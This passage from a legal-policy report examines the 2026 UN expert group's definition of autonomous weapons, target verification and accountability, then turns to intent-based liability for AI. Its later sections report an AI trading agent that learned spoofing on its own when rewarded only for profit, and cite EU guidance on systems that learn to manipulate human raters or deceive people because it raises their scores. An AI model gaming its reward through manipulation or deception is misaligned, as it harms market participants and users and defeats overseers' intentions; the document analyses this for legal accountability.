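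Before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. This matters most for the phrase about loss of life. On the chair's reading, a weapon that can kill qualifies even if its crew uses it only to destroy an empty radar station. Read alone, the phrase might mean that a weapon qualifies only once it has killed somebody, so nobody could classify it beforehand. An earlier draft of sub-paragraph B had already included a similar point about attacks that damage objects or cause injury.

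The phrase was a late compromise. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of the August 31 debate, records that South Korea had asked for words such as "with lethal force" in the main sentence. Panama objected that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, also protects civilians from injury and attaches no legal meaning to "lethal". New Zealand warned that if the group put lethality in the main sentence, it would have to clarify that the word described the weapon's capability and not the result of each use. The chair's understanding includes almost exactly that clarification.

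The second understanding was that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function affects whether it qualifies. A manufacturer therefore could not take a weapon outside paragraph 25 by describing it in the manual as an aid to reconnaissance. The group had considered proposals to make purpose or primary function part of the test but did not adopt them. Ireland, for example, had called adding "designed to" another loophole. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the EU's AI Act, by contrast, both rely on intended purpose.

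The remaining understanding concerned the exclusion for preselected targets, whose final wording refers to a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh had wanted "group of specific targets" because it feared that "specific group" might include a whole category, such as all tanks of one model, from which the weapon would select targets itself. The chair kept "specific group" but gave it the narrower meaning of a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if the system selects which members of a category to attack.

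That largely meets Bangladesh's concern but not one that Ireland raised. Ireland's delegate argued that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels, and supported a Brazilian proposal to take account of this. Suppose an officer identifies a column of tanks and launches a munition against it. If the munition arrives four minutes later, the officer's choice is still a good guide to what it will hit. If it circles for ten hours first, a person will still have determined the specific group, but the tanks may have left and an ambulance convoy may be on the same road.

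Directive 3000.09 addresses time and distance in its rule on when a weapon must break off an engagement, rather than in its definition. In notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre concludes that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unlimited in time or distance. A CCW instrument could contain a similar limit, but the limit would not apply to the circling munition if the exclusion had already removed that munition from the instrument's scope.

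The exclusion also fits poorly with a definition based on capability, because it depends on what the crew does before a particular attack, while the munition's ability to choose its own targets stays the same. The same munition could therefore count as autonomous in one attack and not in the next. This causes little trouble for rules about how soldiers conduct an attack. It is harder to reconcile with rules about design and testing, which the group's report also contains, because engineers must know whether those rules apply before anybody has planned an attack. The sensible solution is to treat a weapon as autonomous during development if any realistic use would qualify, and to apply the exclusion only when forces use it.

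Another, less noticeable late change replaced the June text's requirement for "functionally integrated" components with one for components "operating together". The chair told delegations that the two phrases meant the same thing. EJIL: Talk! disputes this with the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be said to operate together.

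In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the device that first spots a target may differ from one attack to the next, and it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. If every device that could contribute counts as a part, states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions might have to review ordinary sensors as if they were weapons. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether the group intended it. The new wording would also make it easier to include the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets, which CSIS wanted the American definition to cover.

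The chair's statements are good evidence of what delegations thought they were accepting, and no delegation challenged them before he suspended the meeting. But they are one person's statements and not part of paragraph 25, so a government that dislikes them may later rely on the paragraph's wording alone. Türkiye, the only state to respond, said it was not addressing paragraph 25, then recorded that it regards the characterization as descriptive and open to revision. It added that the report creates no new legal obligations.

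Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report as a whole "significantly watered down". According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few states had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still described the common understanding as no minor feat.

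### Selection as shared work

Shortly before the final session, Sari argued that delegations were debating the wrong words. In military practice, selecting a target is a long process, though "select" sounds like a single act. For a planned attack under NATO's procedure, the alliance's governing council first approves the kinds of target that forces may consider. Analysts then locate particular objects, study them and put them on a list of candidates. Reviewers check the intelligence and whether an attack would be lawful. Commanders rank the remaining targets and approve a final list, and the crew must confirm that it has found the right object before it attacks.

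Each stage removes some candidate targets, and a machine could in principle carry out any stage. Militaries already use software for many separate tasks, but no existing system performs the whole sequence. A weapon in flight has access to far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, so it will usually perform only the last few tasks.

In the example of the drone that destroyed the farmer's tractor, officers decided before the launch that enemy armour was worth attacking, engineers built a profile of an armoured vehicle, and an operator chose the valley. The drone then found the tractor and matched it to the profile. Both the people and the drone therefore took part in selecting the tractor.

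"Identify" is just as ambiguous. Sari finds five meanings in the group's debates:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the very object that the operator chose
- matching it against a stored profile
- building that profile before the weapon is launched
- classifying the object in law as a military target

The drone did the third of these badly, and people did the fourth. If "identify" included all five, the definition would cover no current weapon, because none does all five without human intervention.

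This also weakens the case for "and/or". If people do all the selecting and the weapon only recognises and attacks what they chose, it is attacking a preselected target, so the second sentence of sub-paragraph A excludes it whichever connector the drafters use. If people do all the identifying and the weapon does the selecting, it is applying their criteria to objects they have already found, which is also very close to attacking preselected targets. In Sari's view, the exclusion therefore removes almost everything that "or" adds to the definition.

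Sari would return to "select and engage", with "select" understood to include identification. Officials would then classify a weapon by establishing which selection tasks people had completed before activating it and which they had left to it. The weapon would fall inside the definition if it had to find members of a category, but outside if it only had to hit an object that people had already chosen.

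There are good arguments for keeping "identify" as a separate verb alongside "select" and "engage". At the March 2026 session, some delegations argued that it reflects the targeting process more accurately and supports the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The tractor case also supports keeping it, because the drone's mistake lay in recognising the object, not in choosing it over others, and a separate verb draws attention to that kind of mistake.

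They can also reply that describing a division of labour doesn't set a threshold. People and machines share the work in almost every modern weapon, so a treaty would still have to specify how much the machine must do. Three named functions at least give an official something to check. And Sari draws the line between a category and a specific target, as sub-paragraph A already does.

The two positions therefore differ less in practice than in theory. Sari is right that the verbs cannot settle hard cases by themselves, but three verbs together with sub-paragraph A and the chair's explanation of it come close to the test Sari recommends. Reopening the list would also risk a compromise that took two years to reach. Drafters could get most of the benefit by restoring the September 2025 definition of "identify", which would rule out the other four meanings.

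### Four weapons put to the test

The table shows how the definitions apply to three weapons and a piece of software. The entries for paragraph 25 depend on the chair's understandings being correct.

| Weapon or system | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC, 2015 | United Kingdom, 2017 | China, 2018 | Paragraph 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine triggered by pressure | No, exempt | Arguable | No | No, since it cannot learn | No |
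| Missile fired at a designated radar | No, semi-autonomous | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Software whose target recommendations an officer always accepts | No | No | No | No | No, unless approval is optional |

The verbs "select" and "engage" exclude a pressure-plate mine, because the plate reacts to weight and, as Sari notes, applies no criteria that would distinguish one victim from another. The human-absence clause does not exclude it, since a mine explodes without any intervention by the person who laid it. States also had a practical reason to leave mines out, because another CCW protocol already regulates them. The verbs would less clearly exclude a mine that compared the sound of passing engines with a stored signature and exploded only under a tank, because it would be matching an object against a profile. The better argument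 for excluding that mine would be that the other protocol applies.

An anti-radar missile homes in on the signals that a radar gives off. If the crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, the missile corrects its own aim but does not select the target. If the crew instead fires it into an area, set to attack any radar of a certain type, as operators do with the Harpy munition, the crew chooses only the category and the missile finds a particular radar within it. Some missiles may be able to work in both ways, and whether the exclusion applies to them depends entirely on how the crew uses them.

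Phalanx meets all three verbs of paragraph 25. Its crew chooses only a category of objects to treat as threats, not a specific group. Its main job is to shoot down missiles, which have nobody on board, but militaries also use guns of this kind against aircraft, so they can cause loss of life. Under the chair's understandings, that capability is decisive and primary function is irrelevant. A state that wanted to exclude such guns would have needed one of the proposals that the group did not adopt.

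Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the rest of the report covers and does not ban any of them, so this result is not absurd. A gun that fires at fast objects over open sea, under a crew's supervision, could satisfy sensible rules on human control fairly easily.

The hardest case is software that recommends targets to an officer. Suppose it proposes 60 targets a day, and the officer approves each within a few seconds and has never rejected one. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that an earlier rolling text would not have covered such decision-support systems. Sari explains that these systems fall outside definitions of autonomous weapons because at least one human decision separates their output from the use of force.

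The officer's approval is that decision, at least formally. Yet the software carried out most of the process that led to the attack, including the search and the comparison of candidates. Some delegations objected to a cumulative definition because a system would not count as selecting targets if a person simply approved everything it proposed. Sari expects an inclusive reading of "select" to solve the problem, because one click at the end would no longer amount to selection by a human. That reading solves only part of the problem, because the click is still an intervention by a person operating the system. The human-absence clause would therefore exclude the software even if everyone agreed that it had selected the targets.

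European data protection authorities disregard a reviewer who has no real influence on an automated decision, but the main sentence of paragraph 25 does not require human intervention to be more than nominal. Drafters could add that an intervention counts only if the person has the time, information and authority to reject the target. The definition would then cover many more systems, including some that their users consider firmly under human control, so states with such systems would probably resist the change.

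Paragraph 25 may already cover the software if it is linked to armed drones and has a setting that lets it send them targets without waiting for approval. Together, the software and the drones would be capable of attacking without human intervention. They would qualify even if the officer had never used the setting, just as the American definition covers a weapon with an autonomous mode that its crew avoids. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the settings as well as how the officer uses the software.

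### Two years to draft an instrument

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements in its report and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

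The conference ended on November 21, 2026 with a compromise between these positions. Governments opened a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons, AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and others that have the technology were reluctant. Experts now have two years to draft the text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

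The experts can change the definition, since the chair called paragraph 25 a working characterization and sub-paragraph (c) allows for future understandings. Governments will have more reason to dispute the definition's wording if the instrument is to be binding, because those with guns like Phalanx on their ships would then have to show that the guns comply.

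## What commanders still owe after a weapon selects its own target

A weapon that fits paragraph 25 selects its own targets, but the law of armed conflict still requires people to check those targets. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans an attack, or decides to launch one, to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything else the protocol protects. The rule is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

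When an officer launches an autonomous weapon, nobody yet knows which object it will hit, so it is unclear how the officer can verify that object, or whether the weapon is allowed to do so instead.

### What verification involves

British doctrine, which Sari follows on this point, extends the duty beyond senior commanders to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. An attacker who checks the target as well as the circumstances allow, and is still wrong, has not broken the rule. Delegates at the conference that drafted the protocol rejected a version that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly.

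States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual requires it to be more likely than not, while French and Spanish doctrine requires "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A manual can leave that threshold vague, but someone has to enter a figure for it into an autonomous weapon's software.

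Sari divides verification into four components:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assessing how reliable that information is, for instance whether an image is recent
- characterizing the target in law, by deciding whether it counts as a military objective
- individuating the target, by confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier steps were about

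Identifying the individual target matters because the duty concerns particular objects, not categories. An officer may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The duty also continues until the attack, since an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective once the unit has moved out. When people choose the target, a crew usually completes the last part of the duty just before firing, by positively identifying the object in front of it.

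In the example of the drone and the tractor, people correctly classed enemy armour as a lawful target. The mistake came in choosing the particular object to attack, a step they had left to the drone.

### Two munitions and four components

Sari tests this scheme on two arrangements modelled on real Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a munition that flies to a set area and circles, searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

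The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets by comparing its optical sensor data with characteristics it has learned beforehand. In standard use, the crew assigns each bomb a particular target, which would put the weapon outside paragraph 25. The manufacturer lets the user's rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack something else. Sari therefore imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and chooses among them.

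| Component | Harpy | SPICE-250, more autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects signals | People build the target profiles; the weapon scans the area |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each match | The same, but with visual features |
| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon alters its own profiles |
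| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which must also track the object until impact |

Both weapons do part of the verification after launch, but the imagined SPICE-250 does more. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its signal, the same feature people used to define the category. The SPICE-250 has to rely on visual features that usually accompany a self-propelled gun, and a tractor towing machinery might share some of them. It also has to keep tracking the right object between detection and strike, a problem that hardly arises for the Harpy.

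Learning would make the division less clear, because a weapon that changed its own target profiles during a mission would partly redo the legal characterization that people had completed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW chair's December 2025 draft, would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

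### Whether every legal judgment must come before launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make these legal judgments beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them. At activation, the commander must be satisfied that every strike that could follow will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active.

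Sari replies that the commander cannot complete the verification at activation, because there is no particular object yet to verify. If the law required people to make every legal determination, and verification could happen only after people had stopped intervening, nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC wants to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

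The same difficulty affects other duties. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can compare the two for a particular strike without knowing what the target is and what stands near it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari describes three ways to comply after launch:

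- The weapon can hand control back to a person, along with the information needed to judge, but this slows the attack.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself, though current systems are widely thought incapable of weighing civilian harm against military advantage.
- The weapon can break off whenever an attack would need a judgment it cannot make, which makes it less useful.

Sari also points out that Article 57 names the people who owe the duty but does not require them to perform every step in person. If a person could feasibly verify the target better than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible would normally require that person's involvement. But if human checking would eliminate nearly all the military advantage, a capable enough machine could perform all four components. That exception is easy to accept for a ship's gun that has only seconds to stop a missile. It would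 be dangerous if commanders could invoke it whenever checking was inconvenient, and some might try to, because "feasible" is a vague term.

The ICRC's best answer is to propose limits that would make the advance judgment manageable. Autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose legal status rarely changes between launch and impact. Other limits would restrict the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and confine use to places without civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

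The ICRC contrasts two weapons to show why the type of target matters. A weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, so a commander can judge in advance that anything likely to trigger it will be a lawful target, without knowing which submarine it will be. A weapon that targets utility trucks soldiers have taken over may well attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

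This answers much, but not all, of Sari's objection. A judgment that covers every possible target also covers the one the weapon hits, provided the weapon matches objects to its profile correctly. The ICRC seems to allow for this, because it leaves people to assess whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. On that reading, the Harpy's matching is a technical task and the officer is answerable for relying on it. But the ICRC also says people must decide whether an object is a military objective, and that decision is hard to separate from deciding whether a signal comes from a hostile radar.

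The limits would also rule out many uses that armed forces want, since military objectives and civilians are often close together in cities. This is a practical drawback of the ICRC's position, but it doesn't make the reasoning unsound. Sari's third option has a similar drawback, because a weapon that breaks off an attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property would also be of little use in a city.

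The two views would lead to different investigations of the tractor strike. On the ICRC's view, investigators would concentrate on the launch and ask whether the operator should have expected tractors in a farming valley. Sari's view gives them more reason to also examine what happened after it, including whether the drone's checks were as good as they could feasibly have been. Investigators should examine both, because an officer can choose a sensible area and still send a drone that is bad at recognising tanks.

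The states in the CCW group have not settled the disagreement. The June 2026 draft required "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry it out. Sari urged the group to adopt the first meaning.

Some of the limits the ICRC relies on have also been hard to keep. The December 2025 draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the July 2026 draft of the final report omitted this limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported that draft as a basis for negotiations, but asked states to restore the limit to military objectives by nature and add a ban on weapons that target people.

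### Obligations "not on machines"

The CCW drafts are clearer about who remains responsible. The December 2025 text provides that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". It adds that these states, parties and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons, since responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The June 2026 version kept the point about responsibility but worded it slightly differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed the revised draft's continued coverage of human responsibility and accountability on September 3, the day before the group adopted its report.

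Under these provisions, the operator keeps every duty even if the drone selected the tractor, so the operator's lawyer could not use the verb "select" to argue otherwise. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, welcomed the wording on responsibility because it keeps the principle that machines cannot take over accountability.

Ruling out the machine doesn't identify a responsible person, though. The text makes people accountable "for their decisions", and the operator's decision was to send a drone to look for tanks. If that decision was reasonable, the operator can fully account for it without being to blame for the farmer's death. The engineers and the officers who approved the drone may be in the same position. Some delegations are reassured that the law places obligations on states and individuals and not on machines, but ThePrint reported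 that the chair described some participants as wanting new rules for that same reason.

Other parts of the December draft would do more to close this gap. States would have to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and have effective procedures for investigating possible violations of the law. They should also train personnel in what the weapons can and cannot do. An officer who had been taught that a drone confuses tractors with tanks could hardly claim not to have known. Investigations would work better if states also recorded who approved the target profile, the confidence level, the search area and the time limit, because each of these is a human decision that an investigator can examine.

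### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with sufficiently autonomous weapons, there may be nobody to blame. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He then considers who could answer for the crime:

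- **The programmers** may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict everything that a learning system would do.
- **The commanding officer** sent the aircraft out, but the more autonomous it is, the less the officer's orders determine whom it attacks.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He accepts that an army could assign responsibility to the officer, as it might when a shell lands in the wrong place, but thinks this would be unfair if the machine really chose the target itself.

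His argument therefore depends on reading "select" to mean choosing for reasons of one's own. It applies to an aircraft that has such reasons, but hardly at all to the Harpy. An officer who launches a Harpy is more like an artillery commander who knows that some shells will miss. Either can fairly be asked whether the risk was justified.

Even in Sparrow's example, the officer may be at fault for launching the aircraft. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict to "blind firing", and considers it an indiscriminate attack. On that view, it is wrong to launch an aircraft that might do almost anything, whatever it then does. The ICRC has also proposed a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, which would prohibit the attack in Sparrow's example. It proposed this partly because a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder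 it may look similar to a sensor.

These replies don't cover a reliable weapon that makes a rare mistake after everyone has taken proper care. But human soldiers also make honest mistakes, and the law doesn't usually treat those as crimes, so such a mistake doesn't necessarily leave an accountability gap. It does if a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. A gunner who saw the farmer in the cab and fired anyway could face trial for murder. If the drone attacked after its camera recorded the farmer just as clearly, no person would have seen him and chosen to fire.

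### Why criminal law reaches few of these cases

Command responsibility does not easily fill this gap, because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent, and its commander cannot punish it. A court could extend the rule by analogy, but only by treating the drone as a kind of soldier, which contradicts the "not on machines" provision.

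The commander's own conduct may be a crime, but the main offence is narrow. The Rome Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and an operator looking for tanks did not intend to attack a farmer. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a broader test in *Galić*, holding that wilfully attacking civilians could include doing so recklessly. An officer who ignored reports that a drone confused tractors with tanks might be guilty under that test but not under the Rome Statute. The statute does not list failure to verify a target as a war crime in itself.

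The requirement of intent is harder to apply when an officer launches many weapons. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object in one launch out of a hundred. An officer who launches one drone can reasonably expect it to behave correctly, but with 500 launches the officer should expect about five wrongful strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Yet the officer intends none of them, and a prosecutor would have to prove intent for a particular strike.

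### State responsibility and war torts

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation for violations. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW group confirmed in 2022 that a state bears international responsibility for its wrongful acts involving these weapons. The farmer's family would not need to show which officer or engineer was to blame.

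However, the state is responsible only if there was a violation. If everyone involved did everything feasible to verify the target, they complied with Article 57, and the state may owe the family nothing. The family would also struggle to find a court, since it is usually governments that bring claims against each other under international law. State responsibility therefore works best when somebody was careless but investigators cannot establish who.

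The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" to deal with what remains. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. In a 2016 article, she argued that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be answerable for serious violations of this kind. *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to all weapons, and to harm that civilians suffer from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. Under the later proposal, the family would have a claim because the strike killed a civilian, and no one would have to determine whether the drone, the operator or the engineers had "selected" him.

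War torts would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone who can fairly be blamed, because a state can pay compensation without any particular person being blamed. A rich state might also treat compensation as a cost of using cheap but unreliable drones. Still, that cost would give it a reason to buy better ones, even when no prosecutor could prove a crime.

The greater obstacle is political. Governments have sometimes paid the families of civilians killed in war, but usually as a gesture and without admitting liability, and few would welcome a binding duty to pay for lawful attacks. A narrower rule might have a better chance in the CCW talks, such as one requiring a state to compensate civilians whom an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake, whether or not anyone was careless. Since the state chose to let a machine do the last step of verification, it is reasonable for the state to pay when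 the machine gets that step wrong.

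## Rules that depend on intention

Beyond war crimes, liability often depends on intention in copyright, free speech and criminal law generally, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that people do, so such rules might shield the use of AI programs from liability. This danger is greatest when a trained system works out harmful conduct that no person planned, because then nobody seems to have had the required intention.

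### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Many American criminal statutes follow the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that distinguishes four mental states. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that helps tell them apart. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

Bob lights the fire to get the insurance money, so he acts with purpose towards the money. He acts with knowledge towards the car, because he is practically certain that it will burn, though he does not want it to. If he also realises that the fire may spread to a neighbour's house and lights it anyway, he is reckless about the house. If it never occurs to him that a lodger may be asleep upstairs, though a reasonable person would have checked, he is negligent about the lodger. Lawyers call purpose "direct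 intent". Many courts also treat a result as intended if the person knew it was almost certain, which lawyers call "indirect intent".

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require someone to have had a particular thought. The engineers who trained a system may have had no such thought about a method the system found itself. They can still be negligent, because negligence depends on what they should have realised. They also meet the knowledge requirement if they find out about the method and leave the system running. A rule that requires knowledge therefore gives a company some reason not to look closely at what its system does. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving that a company avoided looking on purpose is hard.

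### A trading system that learns to spoof

Congress banned spoofing in American commodity and futures markets in 2010. The statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Spoofers place a large order that they do not want anyone to accept, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand.

Suppose a trading system has ten futures contracts to sell. It displays a bid for 500 more, other traders take this as a sign of strong demand, and the price rises. The system sells its ten contracts for $100 more than it would otherwise have received, then cancels the bid. If it left the bid in place, others would sell it 500 contracts at the inflated price, and it would lose $900 when the price fell back.

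| What the system does | Extra gain on the ten contracts | Loss on the large bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells without the large bid | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Displays the large bid, then cancels it | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Displays the large bid and leaves it | $100 | $900 | −$800 |

A person who planned to display and cancel the bid would be spoofing. But a system could find the same pattern by trial and error if the firm's engineers rewarded it only for profit. In simulated-market experiments published in 2022, David Byrd found that a trading agent trained only to maximise profit discovered spoofing by itself.

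The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, interprets the ban as requiring intent beyond recklessness. That requirement did not prevent a jury from convicting the trader Michael Coscia in 2015, in the first criminal trial under the ban. Coscia had used software too, but prosecutors could find his intention in the instructions he gave its programmer, who testified that Coscia had wanted large orders that would act as decoys.

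The firm with the learned system never gave such instructions. Its engineers knew that the system would cancel many bids, but the makers of almost every electronic trading system know the same about theirs, because honest traders withdraw bids whenever the market moves. To commit the crime, someone must intend, when placing a bid, to cancel it, and nobody at the firm was thinking about any particular bid. Regulators could still accuse the firm of failing to supervise its trading, which is a less serious charge.

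### The programmer's state of mind in Quoine v B2C2

A court in Singapore had to decide whose mental state counts when two programs trade with each other. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market with very few orders. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to offer ether, a digital currency, at about 10 bitcoin each when it had too little market data to set a normal price. Quoine's system automatically bought ether for customers whose loans it was closing out, at roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

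In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. That defence depended on what B2C2 had known about the buyers' mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they took place. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked to the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won.

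This approach suits deterministic software like B2C2's, which always produced the same output from the same input. The programmer had chosen the 10-bitcoin price, so the court could ask him why. The engineers of the learned trading system never chose to display decoy bids, so asking them why the system did so would reveal little. A court that followed the majority would probably find no intention to spoof.

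One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test doesn't require evidence of what the programmer was thinking, so it could apply to a learned system too. But it would be less useful for spoofing, since a cancelled bid is not an obvious error.

### Manipulation without a manipulator in the EU's AI Act

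Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI even if no person intended the manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. It covers both providers and deployers, which use such systems under their own authority, and it has three main elements:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
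- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to materially distort a person's behavior", and only physical or psychological harm (quoted in Grady, 2022, *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*). "In order to" describes a purpose, so a company could have argued that it had no such purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how the final text came to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, and distortion that is only an "effect" of the system.

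The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) state that the "objective" in Article 5 may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". An objective that nobody chose can therefore help to make a product illegal. The Commission distinguishes the objective from the intended purpose, because a provider that wants to manipulate people will rarely put that in the instructions.

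In its guidelines, the Commission also considers that the ban covers systems that learn to manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may pick up manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples, or when human ratings guide its training, if manipulating the raters earns higher scores. The Commission takes a similar view of deception, which a system may learn simply because deceiving people improves its performance.

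The word "purposefully" is harder to reconcile with this reading. The change from "in order to" to "the objective, or the effect" removed the need for a purpose to distort behaviour, but the technique itself must still be "purposefully manipulative", unless it is subliminal or deceptive. A provider could argue that only people have purposes. The Commission says in its guidelines that the phrase covers techniques that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. This is a minimal reading of "purposefully", since it depends on what the technique does and not on what anyone thinks. The Court of Justice may or may not accept it, and the Commission itself says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

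The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against reasonably likely significant harm. It also excludes most "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce by accident, if the provider warns users and builds in safeguards. The guidelines give no test for distinguishing incidental from purposeful manipulation.

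Foreseeability limits the ban further. Under Recital 29 of the Act, nobody need have intended the harm, but it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or control. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot meant to encourage healthy living that pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably have expected users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and took no suitable precautions. It does not apply if a user becomes depressed because of life events unrelated to the chatbot.

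If a system learned to manipulate people on its own, regulators will probably judge its provider much as in a negligence case, by examining what the provider should have foreseen and what it did about it. The Future of Privacy Forum still considers the overall threshold high and partly subjective, because regulators must show both a substantial effect on people's choices and significant harm.

### Texas and the intentions of developers and deployers

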